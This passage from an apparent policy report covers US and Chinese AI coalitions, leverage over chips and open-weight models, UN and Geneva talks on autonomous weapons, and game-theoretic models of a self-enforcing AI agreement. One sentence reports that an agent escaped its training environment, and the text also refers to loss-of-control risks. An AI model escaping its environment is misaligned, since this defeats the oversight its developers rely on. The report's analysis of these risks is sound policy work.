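Rivalry can also make both memberships more valuable, because each power bids for support. This can make joining both coalitions more attractive but also more dangerous. If China raised its offer from 4 to 7, the state would accept up to a 0.7 chance of expulsion. If the United States then raised its offer from 10 to 14, the limit would fall to 0.5.

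The example assumes that an expelled state would lose everything it gets from the United States, but much of that does not depend on membership in Pax Silica. Kazakhstan needed an American licence to import chips for its first supercomputer before the grouping existed, and companies can invest in countries that belong to no coalition. If the state lost only 3 of the 10, it would gain by joining both coalitions even if expulsion were certain, because the Chinese coalition adds 4. For the threat of expulsion to work, Washington would have to withhold licences as well as membership.

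It also assumes that a state must join WAICO to get what China offers. Chan and Tang cite AidData, a research laboratory at an American university, which found Chinese grants and loans for AI-related projects in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. WAICO had 36 signatories besides China in August, so at least 41 of those countries had received money without signing. Of the seven top recipients the reporters name, Cameroon, Kenya, Senegal and Zambia had signed, while Bangladesh, Ghana and Nigeria had not. If a state could get 3 of the 4 without joining WAICO, joining only the American coalition would give it 13, and joining both would be better only while *q* was below 0.1.

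The risk of joining both coalitions also depends on how many other states do so. The United States could expel Kazakhstan and lose one of its coalition's 25 members. If eight members joined WAICO, expelling them all would remove almost a third of the coalition, so each would probably be safer than Kazakhstan is alone. The first state to join both takes the largest risk, which may be one reason no other state has followed Kazakhstan.

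The example also leaves out domestic politics. People living next to a coalition's project may not share a trade minister's view that the coalition is valuable. Maxwell (2026) reported in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines, another member of Pax Silica, protested against a proposed hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### Why chips can be withheld and open-weight models cannot

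American power over other states' AI depends heavily on chips. Chips are physical products, only a few companies make the best ones, and the United States can refuse an export licence before a shipment leaves. It cannot easily take back chips already installed in another country, but a government that wants to expand its data centres or replace old equipment has to keep seeking American approval.

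The United States can also withhold closed models, because they run on computers that their makers control. Tanner and colleagues cite an article by their co-author Cameron Kerry on the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models. A ministry that builds a public service on a closed American model may lose the service at short notice, even if it has never broken a Pax Silica commitment. Asia Society's *ASEAN Hedges with Pax Silica* suggests that Southeast Asian governments could bargain together for advance notice before Washington restricts their access.

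Neither power can take back an open-weight model that a government has copied onto its own machines, whatever coalition the country joins. RUSI notes that Kazakhstan's two main Kazakh-language models use weights that the American company Meta published, so expulsion from Pax Silica would not remove them. But a developer can refuse to publish its next model, leaving users with the old one as they slowly fall behind.

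A government that adopts an open-weight model still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). If each parameter takes one byte, one copy needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory. Kazakhstan's supercomputers use Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, so they would need about twenty chips to hold one copy. A government with a modest stock of chips can therefore run a very capable Chinese model for years, but it would need many more to serve millions of people.

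The American threat is mild for a state that only wants a model to translate documents or answer citizens' questions, but severe for one that wants to sell computing power to others. Open weights also reduce China's leverage over its partners, since a country can download a Chinese model without joining WAICO. Even close American allies can do this. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, told Chan and Tang that Japan would not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications".

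### Kazakhstan, Singapore, Indonesia and the Gulf

Kazakhstan depends on the United States most heavily for chips. In June its AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed agreements with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia, for a data-centre complex at Ekibastuz. The project is planned to include 100,000 graphics processors and $10 billion of investment. Kazakhstan can offer cheap electricity and minerals that chipmakers need. It also has large economic ties with China. Local officials say Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan in 2025, though this figure covers much more than AI.

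When Kazakhstan joined WAICO in July, it could reasonably have thought *q* was close to zero, because the Pax Silica Declaration did not forbid joining. Its response to the later public warning is a better test, and it stayed in both groups. The warning had not stopped American business either, since Kazakhtelecom and a Firebird company signed a further agreement to build a data centre on 2 October. But AI minister Zhaslan Madiyev plans to open the first 186 megawatts only in 2027, and Washington could still refuse chip licences before then. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, called the country's position "very precarious".

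Expelling Kazakhstan would also harm the United States. Stanciuc points out that China used its near-monopoly on critical minerals to retaliate during the tariff war, and Kazakhstan is a possible alternative supplier. Its minerals give it some protection from expulsion that a poorer country without them would lack.

Kazakhstan's main AI law took effect on 18 January 2026, months before the country joined either coalition, so neither coalition can explain it. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev also had his own reasons for going to Shanghai, where he told the conference that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI. RUSI presents WAICO as a way for Kazakhstan to get a say in the rules.

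Singapore has sided with the United States on supply chains. It was a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration. American companies invest there, and Anthropic is opening an office. Yet in November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The government said in October 2026 that it was considering joining WAICO. In the terms of the example, it may be waiting to learn *q*. It has little reason to hurry, because it already has the Chinese model and may get better treatment from both powers while it is undecided.

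Indonesia is a founding member of WAICO and has not joined Pax Silica. Chinese companies own much of its nickel refining, and Microsoft promised in 2024 to invest $1.7 billion in cloud and AI services there. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of Indonesia's National Economic Council, said that the country "should be able to be part of both" and choose the best system. Washington cannot threaten to expel Indonesia from a coalition it has not joined, but it can refuse to admit it or demand that it leave WAICO first. With the example's numbers, Indonesia would accept that demand, giving up 4 to get 10, unless it could already get much of the 10 without joining. Microsoft's investment suggests that it could get some of it.

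Southeast Asian states could get better terms by bargaining together. The Asia Society suggests that if more of them joined Pax Silica, they could ask for technology and for factories to process their minerals at home, as well as mines. This would be difficult if Washington enforces its position that Pax Silica members cannot also belong to WAICO. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members had signed WAICO's agreement by August, and they would then have to withdraw before they could bargain inside Pax Silica alongside Singapore and the Philippines.

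The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in changing its practices to get American chips. In February 2026 the Abu Dhabi company G42 proposed replacing occasional audits with a system that would continuously show where its American chips are, who controls them and what they are being used for. It presented the system as a model for other members of Pax Silica. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in July that Washington had relaxed its chip restrictions on the UAE after the country's support in the Iran conflict. Chip tracking may have helped, but the headline attributes the change to the military support, and a country that cannot offer such support may not get the same terms by adopting the same tracking.

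If G42 uses the system, this will be one of the clearest cases of a coalition changing what a third state does. The UAE would be very unlikely to monitor its own chips so closely if the United States did not care where they went. But the norm would cover only American hardware. In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen, so siding with Washington on chips did not require the UAE to avoid Chinese models.

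Saudi Arabia shows that a state can hedge without formal membership in either coalition. It is not on WAICO's list of signatories, and Middle East AI News does not name it among the Gulf states in Pax Silica or behind the June statement. It has a deal with Nvidia to expand its computing capacity, and in September 2026 its AI company Humain introduced a platform built on a Chinese open model. If Washington objected, it could restrict Saudi access to chips, but there would be no membership to revoke.

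In all these cases, governments decide separately on chips, models and coalition membership. Counting each coalition's members therefore overstates how far the world has divided into camps. The United States can do the most to change that division through chips, which are also where it has the strongest reason to impose conditions.

### Can swing states broker norms?

Some third states hope to do more than choose. *Brokerage in the Black Box* calls South Korea, Singapore and India technological swing states, meaning that they have real technical ability and some freedom to move between the powers. It attributes three strategies to them:

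1. They delay and hedge, putting off commitments while the technology and the rules are unsettled.
2. They side selectively, working with one power on some subjects and the other power, or neither, on others.
3. They mediate between norms, by developing tests, audits and certificates that governments in both camps could accept.

Such states would use the third strategy to vouch for what neither power can check about the other. If engineers cannot fully explain how an AI model reaches its results, others have to rely on institutions that test it and certify how it behaves. A third country whose certificates both powers accepted would help decide what counts as a safe model.

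India and Singapore have had some success as hosts. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration of India's New Delhi summit, but it contained no concrete commitments. In 2025, Singapore brought together researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions, who agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research, but governments were not parties to the agreement. These meetings added to the wording and research ideas that the two camps share, without changing what either power requires of its developers.

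South Korea, Singapore and India have the skills to act as brokers, but they also have a problem, because all three took a side on supply chains by signing both the Pax Silica Declaration and the San Francisco Declaration. Chinese officials may doubt that a member of a group they call an exclusive circle would test Chinese models fairly, or keep what it learned secret from Washington. Kazakhstan belongs to both the American and Chinese groupings, but it does not produce the core technology it uses and would find it hard to certify the most capable models.

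So far, swing states have mostly put off choosing. Delay can be valuable while open-weight models improve and American policy remains unsettled, because a country that waits may avoid a choice it would later regret. But waiting does not create a norm, and the two powers can meanwhile settle standards in WAICO's Council and the San Francisco working groups.

If a government in each camp accepted the same test result from a third state's laboratory, that would be evidence of real brokerage. Singapore is probably the best placed to provide such tests, and its decision on WAICO will show how freely it can work with both camps. If it joined and kept its place in Pax Silica, it would have technical skill and membership in both groups. If Washington expelled it for joining, other Pax Silica members would learn that even a founder could not belong to both.

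## Military AI norms that the strongest powers resist

The American and Chinese coalitions attract members by offering chips, minerals and money, but nobody can offer the United States, Russia or China enough to make them accept limits on their own weapons. Most governments still want such limits, so military AI is a good test of whether a norm can spread when the strongest powers do not lead it or openly oppose it.

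### What the majority want to limit

Under the definition that Human Rights Watch (2024) uses, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them by processing sensor data, without human input. A drone that flies to an area and attacks any vehicle matching a stored profile is autonomous in this sense, but a drone whose pilot picks the target from a video feed is not. Warships have for decades carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and even a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, since the victim sets it off. AI lets machines recognise more kinds of target and look for them in more places.

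Most governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons favour a mixture of bans and restrictions. They would ban weapons that no army could use lawfully, for example because nobody can predict what they will hit. For the rest, they would limit the types of target, the area and the duration of use, and require that a person can switch the weapon off. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. None of these proposals would ban armed forces from using AI, and most would not affect missile defences.

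### Four years of votes at the UN

The UN General Assembly has addressed autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes in December. The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States | Russia | China | India |
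|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For | Against | Abstained | Against |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | For | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | Abstained | For or absent |
| 2026 | 163 for | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The total in the full Assembly in 2023 was probably low because the vote took place three days before Christmas. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) records that 26 members did not vote.

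The United States switched from supporting the resolution to opposing it in 2025, but votes in favour fell by only two, including its own. The list in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* shows that Japan, Britain and South Korea neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. Argentina and Israel are the most likely to have followed the United States. Argentina voted for the resolution in 2024, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), and abstained in 2025 under the same president, Javier Milei, an ally of Trump. Israel went from abstaining to voting against.

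India moved the other way. It voted against the first resolution (Arab News, 2023), then abstained on a later one, and by 2025 neither opposed nor abstained. India has long wanted to keep the subject within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 2025 resolution asked the convention's members to finish their work on autonomous weapons, and this change in the text may explain India's move better than anything the leading powers did.

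In eastern Europe, fear of Russia seems to have mattered more than American influence. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all abstained in 2024, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*, although the United States voted in favour. Of the six, only Poland abstained again in 2025.

The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI that it had supported in 2024. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US objection that the text risked "creating a global governance" regime. The full General Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5.

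Committee support for the resolution on autonomous weapons recovered to 163 states in 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The campaign had counted 156 votes at the same stage a year earlier. American opposition has evidently not led to a broad loss of support, but these resolutions call for little more than further talks. Far fewer states support a binding treaty. The campaign counted 98 in November 2026, including governments that were only open to the idea.

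### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from 1980 and has separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and from 2024 a group of government experts under a Dutch chair worked on a draft of what an agreement might contain. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2026 the experts agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

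The convention's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was to decide whether to negotiate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message, according to Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

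Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. Delegates then met informally to get around the veto. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

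*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks how the wording changed over the last two days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies describe the same outcome.

| When | What the draft told states to do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or merely "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or merely an "instrument or instruments" |
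| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", although the second is almost identical to the opening of the convention's full title. The legal news service Jurist reports that, under the final decision, the experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding. Russia and the United States can each block the instrument at that stage too.

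The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. That view has some merit, because the parties had never before given the experts the task of producing an instrument with a deadline. But the practical gain is small, because the experts' earlier task was already to "formulate" the elements of an instrument, also by consensus.

China's role is less clear. Reports of the last night attribute the objections to Russia and the United States, and The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* adds Israel. China has said at earlier meetings that it favours a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined very narrowly in 2022. Such a weapon had to be lethal, work with no human involvement, be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately and change its own behaviour by learning. Hardly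 any army would want a weapon like that, so China could support a ban without giving anything up. It may also have seen no need to object in November while others were doing so.

Several American allies also wanted a weak text. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel had resisted binding rules. France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. Some of these governments had voted for the UN resolutions, which mentioned future negotiations. They may have been following Washington in Geneva, but Türkiye, Israel and South Korea also had their own reason to resist a treaty, because it could restrict weapons they make and export.

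A Brazilian diplomat said the states that wanted a treaty gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The need for consensus gave the opponents more influence than their numbers would suggest, because they could block binding rules by refusing until time ran out, without persuading anyone that such rules were a bad idea.

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions the day before the conference ended. American diplomats could honor that understanding and still oppose a treaty, but it created no rule for the 126 other parties to the convention.

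### Two voluntary tracks

The United States argued in Geneva for voluntary norms like those in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it had launched in February 2023. The declaration lists good practices but bans nothing. Armed forces should check that AI systems are lawful, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including most American allies but neither China nor Russia.

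The Trump administration does not appear to have renounced the declaration or recruited more states to it. Because the declaration is voluntary, it has no exit procedure, and a government can stop following it without announcing anything. An ally that still follows it would find it hard to tell whether the United States does.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Each summit produced a non-binding document that governments could endorse.

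| Summit | Governments attending | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 80 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 | No | No |

The number of endorsing countries held steady in Seoul, when China stopped endorsing, but fell by about 25 in A Coruña, when the United States stopped as well. We would expect this pattern if many governments follow the United States on military matters and few follow China.

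The A Coruña document set out twenty principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command, and was more concrete than its predecessors. Yasmin Afina, of the UN's institute for disarmament research, said that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. They might have refused even if the United States had signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were in a prisoner's dilemma because none wanted to restrain itself more than its adversaries did. Canada, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed the principles although the United States, their close partner, did not.

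The UN resolution on autonomous weapons lost almost no support when the United States reversed its position, while the summit lost roughly two in five of its endorsers between Seoul and A Coruña. One possible reason is that the resolution calls for more talks between diplomats, whereas the summit's principles describe what a government's own army should do. Defence ministries have more reason to care about those principles, and about whether the strongest army in their alliance will observe them. Checking how much the governments that endorsed in Seoul but not in A Coruña depend on American forces would test this explanation better than comparing the totals.

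Even the endorsements are weak evidence of restraint. Sweijs and Romansky note that critics faulted both the declaration and the first REAIM document for failing to define "responsible AI". They also counted at least seven international initiatives on military AI by 2024, so a government could choose whichever required the least.

The United States declined to endorse a set of guidelines in Spain, then asked in Geneva nine months later for guidelines instead of a treaty. Governments that want a treaty therefore have reason to doubt that the United States would support a nonbinding text, although it may have objected to particular principles in the guidelines presented in Spain.

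### The landmine ban as a precedent

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. In May 1996 a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the forum that now discusses autonomous weapons, agreed to restrict mines but not to ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every willing government to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Participating governments negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, the others refused, and it stayed out of the treaty along with Russia and China. The treaty took effect in March 1999, and more than 160 states eventually joined.

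Some countries that did not sign the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines also changed their conduct. The United States has used almost no such mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and it stopped making them in the late 1990s. In 2014 the Obama administration said that it would not use them outside the Korean peninsula and would bring its other practices into line with the treaty. American officials were judging their policy by a treaty they had not signed, which is good evidence that it influenced them. But Congress had already stopped mine exports in 1992, so the treaty cannot explain all the American restraint.

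The stigma's effect on China is less certain. Outside estimates once put China's stockpile at 110 million mines, and in 2014 it said it had fewer than five million. It may have been responding to the stigma, or only clearing out old stock. Russia shows no sign of being influenced and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022.

American restraint on anti-personnel mines also proved reversible. President Trump loosened the policy in 2020, and President Biden tightened it again in 2022. In November 2024, Biden approved sending the mines to Ukraine, which belonged to the treaty banning them.

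In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. All five border Russia and said they needed every means of defence against an invasion. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not provide for that. By ignoring the norm, Russia had therefore changed how members behaved, although the treaty's supporters had hoped that members would influence outsiders.

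Departures from the mine ban treaty have not spread beyond states that fear a Russian attack. In late 2025 the General Assembly voted 159 to 1, with 19 abstentions, for a resolution promoting the treaty, and Russia cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations. The ban can evidently survive for a generation without the strongest powers and still lose members when one of those powers directly threatens them. Four of the five states that left also abstained in a 2024 vote on autonomous weapons, so they would probably be among the hardest to bring into a treaty on those weapons.

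### Are autonomous weapons worth more than mines?

Sceptics reply that mines were a poor test because great powers could easily do without them. Fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces in the Gulf War, said so in an open letter in 1996. Fewer generals would probably say the same about autonomous weapons now. Jamming the radio link to its pilot makes a remotely piloted drone useless, but a drone that can choose its own target can continue its mission. Both sides in Ukraine have looked for ways around jamming. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before American diplomats went to Geneva.

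States could also cheat more easily on limits on autonomous weapons than on a ban on landmines. Sweijs and Romansky argue that norms spread more readily when key states can accept them, others can verify compliance, and someone can enforce them. A government can let observers watch it destroy its mines, and injuries from newly laid mines are evidence of a breach. But a software update can make a drone autonomous, and inspectors may not be able to tell from its wreckage whether a person chose the target.

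This makes the great powers unlikely to support a broad ban on autonomous weapons, but it is weaker evidence that they would reject a narrow one. An army can use AI to navigate, resist jamming and suggest targets while still requiring a person to approve each attack on people. The hardest cases arise when the link to that person fails. A state will not want its drones to turn back if it expects its enemy to let drones strike without approval.

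The sceptics' distinction between mines and AI is also weaker than it looks, because a weapon's value depends on who might attack. Finland and Poland gave up mines when they thought an invasion unlikely, and wanted them back once they no longer thought so. Some states that now see autonomous weapons as essential may change their minds once they have cheap defences against drones, or after a neighbour's drones kill their civilians.

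The more serious difference from 1997 may be where the middle-sized producers stand. Britain and France, both critical states, backed the mine ban. In November 2026, Britain was resisting binding rules and France wanted only some rules to be binding. Türkiye, a major exporter of armed drones, abstained on the UN resolution in 2024 and 2025. Unless some of these governments change their position, a treaty on autonomous weapons would lack middle-sized producers as well as the three strongest military powers.

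### A weak text or a treaty without the producers

States that want binding rules can spend the next two years in the CCW or start negotiations elsewhere. Anything the CCW adopts will have the consent of the United States, Russia and China, whose armed forces matter most. But a text all three accept may do little more than restate the existing laws of war.

If the majority went elsewhere, it could write stronger rules and adopt them by vote. One government could invite the others, as Canada did, or the General Assembly could open negotiations. The Assembly did something similar with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, the Assembly adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. But the United States voted for that treaty and would probably oppose this one.

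Whether a strict treaty would do more good than a weak text that everyone accepts depends on who would join the treaty and how far outsiders would respond. In a hypothetical year with 100 unlawful attacks by autonomous weapons, the weak text prevents 5, while the treaty prevents 90 percent of its members' attacks. If its members would have made 20 of the 100, the treaty prevents 18 and is much better, even if no outsider changes its conduct. If the members are mostly states without such weapons and would have made only 2, it prevents fewer than 2 and would also have to reduce the outsiders' 98 attacks by a little over 3 percent to match the weak text.

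The American record on mines suggests that a treaty could have a small effect on states that don't join, though the Russian record suggests that some would not respond at all. Which states join matters more, because a treaty that included Britain, South Korea and Türkiye could change what several active producers build and sell. With only the seven sponsors and similar states, it would depend almost entirely on stigma.

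Delay also makes restrictions harder for armies to accept. The Associated Press reports that armies have not yet widely deployed drones that can strike on their own, though campaigners say some have already been used in war. By 2028, more armies will probably have bought these drones, trained with them and planned around them, so each will have more to give up.

The majority could also take part in the CCW until 2028 while preparing a treaty elsewhere. That would put some pressure on Russia and the United States, since blocking the CCW text would no longer stop the others from adopting rules. But Britain, France and Germany, the governments a separate treaty would need most, could use the CCW talks as a reason to stay out of the unofficial ones.

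## What an international AI agreement would need in order to hold

A treaty on autonomous weapons could do some good without the strongest powers, but a limit on the most capable AI models would need both the United States and China. Each government would have to keep the limit while suspecting the other of breaking it, and no court could compel either of them. Such an agreement has to be self-enforcing, which means each party expects to do better by complying than by cheating or leaving. Whether they expect this depends on what leaders believe about an AI race, what they can measure and detect, who else joins, and how the agreement ends.

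### A shared belief that racing is worse

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use a simple model to show when two powers would keep an agreement to restrain AI development. Keeping it is worth 1 to each. Winning a race would be worth *U*, and losing it nothing. With probability *p* the race ends in a catastrophe, such as a war or a loss of control over AI, which is also worth nothing. If the side that cheats first wins the race with probability *w*, neither side gains by cheating as long as

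*U*(1 − *p*)*w* < 1

If leaders set the value of victory, *U*, at 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent, cheating is worthwhile only if their chance of winning is better than 74 percent. If they set *U* at 2, a 56 percent chance is enough. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. *U* is close to 1 for a government that mainly wants to keep what it has, but could be from 2 to 10 for one that values each further gain as much as the last.

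Detection affects this model only through *w*, because a state has less time to build a lead if its rival quickly notices the cheating. An example with invented numbers makes the role of detection clearer by treating it separately. Suppose winning is worth 100, an even balance of power 50, and defeat or catastrophe 0.

- Mutual restraint with a 2 percent risk of catastrophe is worth 0.98 × 50 = 49.
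- An open race with even odds and a 20 percent risk is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40.
- Undetected cheating with a 70 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent risk is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 = 63.

Both sides prefer restraint (worth 49 to each) to a race (worth 40), but each would gain more by cheating undetected (worth 63). If the other side detects cheating with probability *d*, and detection returns both to the race, cheating is worth 40*d* + 63(1 − *d*). This exceeds 49 when *d* is below 14/23, so inspections can be imperfect but must catch cheating at least about 61 percent of the time to deter it.

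The answer changes a great deal with how dangerous leaders think AI is. The table raises or lowers all three risks together.

| Leaders' estimate of the risks | Restraint | Open race | Undetected cheating | Detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 48 | 30 | 56 | 31% |
| As in the example | 49 | 40 | 63 | 61% |
| A quarter as high | 49.75 | 47.5 | 68.25 | 89% |
| No risk | 50 | 50 | 70 | 100% |

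A government that sees no danger in racing loses nothing if its rival catches it breaking the agreement, because it values racing as much as restraint. Inspectors would have to be certain of catching it. The less worried of the two governments therefore determines how good the inspections must be.

A power that is ahead may not sign. If it expects to win an open race 70 percent of the time, the race is worth 56 to it, more than the 49 it would get from an equal agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could offer concessions. With a 60–40 division, the agreement would be worth 58.8 to the leader and 39.2 to the weaker side, which could expect only 24 from a race.

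Some of the people building AI already think the current pace is too dangerous, but a developer may find it hard to slow down alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its training environment. The company complained that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

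Beijing and Washington could support the same limit on AI even if they feared different risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks, from preventive war to a gradual transfer of power to AI systems, that rest on largely separate assumptions. Beijing might worry most about one of these and Washington about another.

The best reason for doubt is that leaders may not consider defeat as bad as catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that their model treats the two alike, although most governments would rather lose to other humans than to a machine. If defeat is worth 10 instead of 0, an open race is worth 44 and undetected cheating is worth 65.7. The detection rate needed to deter cheating then rises from 61 to 77 percent.

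### Something measurable to limit

Most proposals would limit training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, because inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that MIRI researchers published in November 2025, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. The ban would cover any new training run as large as that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

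Compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Rules that apply only above that threshold, like California's, would apparently not cover them. Better algorithms achieve more with the same number of operations, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models every year. MIRI's draft would also restrict research on algorithms, but inspectors can't check that by counting, as they can with chips.

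In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. If it always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2; at one quarter, its perplexity is 4, so lower is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

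Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for making perplexity a shared measure and published OpenAI's own scores. Under the main proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

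In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, urged other laboratories to accept limits of this kind. Constantin noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported that Altman and Pachocki had earlier called for an international body that could slow development if necessary. Such a body could also check the limits, but governments would have to create it.

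One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that it also reflects gains from better algorithms. Its main weakness is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, when the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for success.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. OpenAI's own models illustrate the first drawback. The scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of an index of overall capability.

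| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 could therefore have missed nearly all of the company's progress.

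The second drawback is that developers could worsen a model's score without making it less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, although it could still do almost anything useful. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

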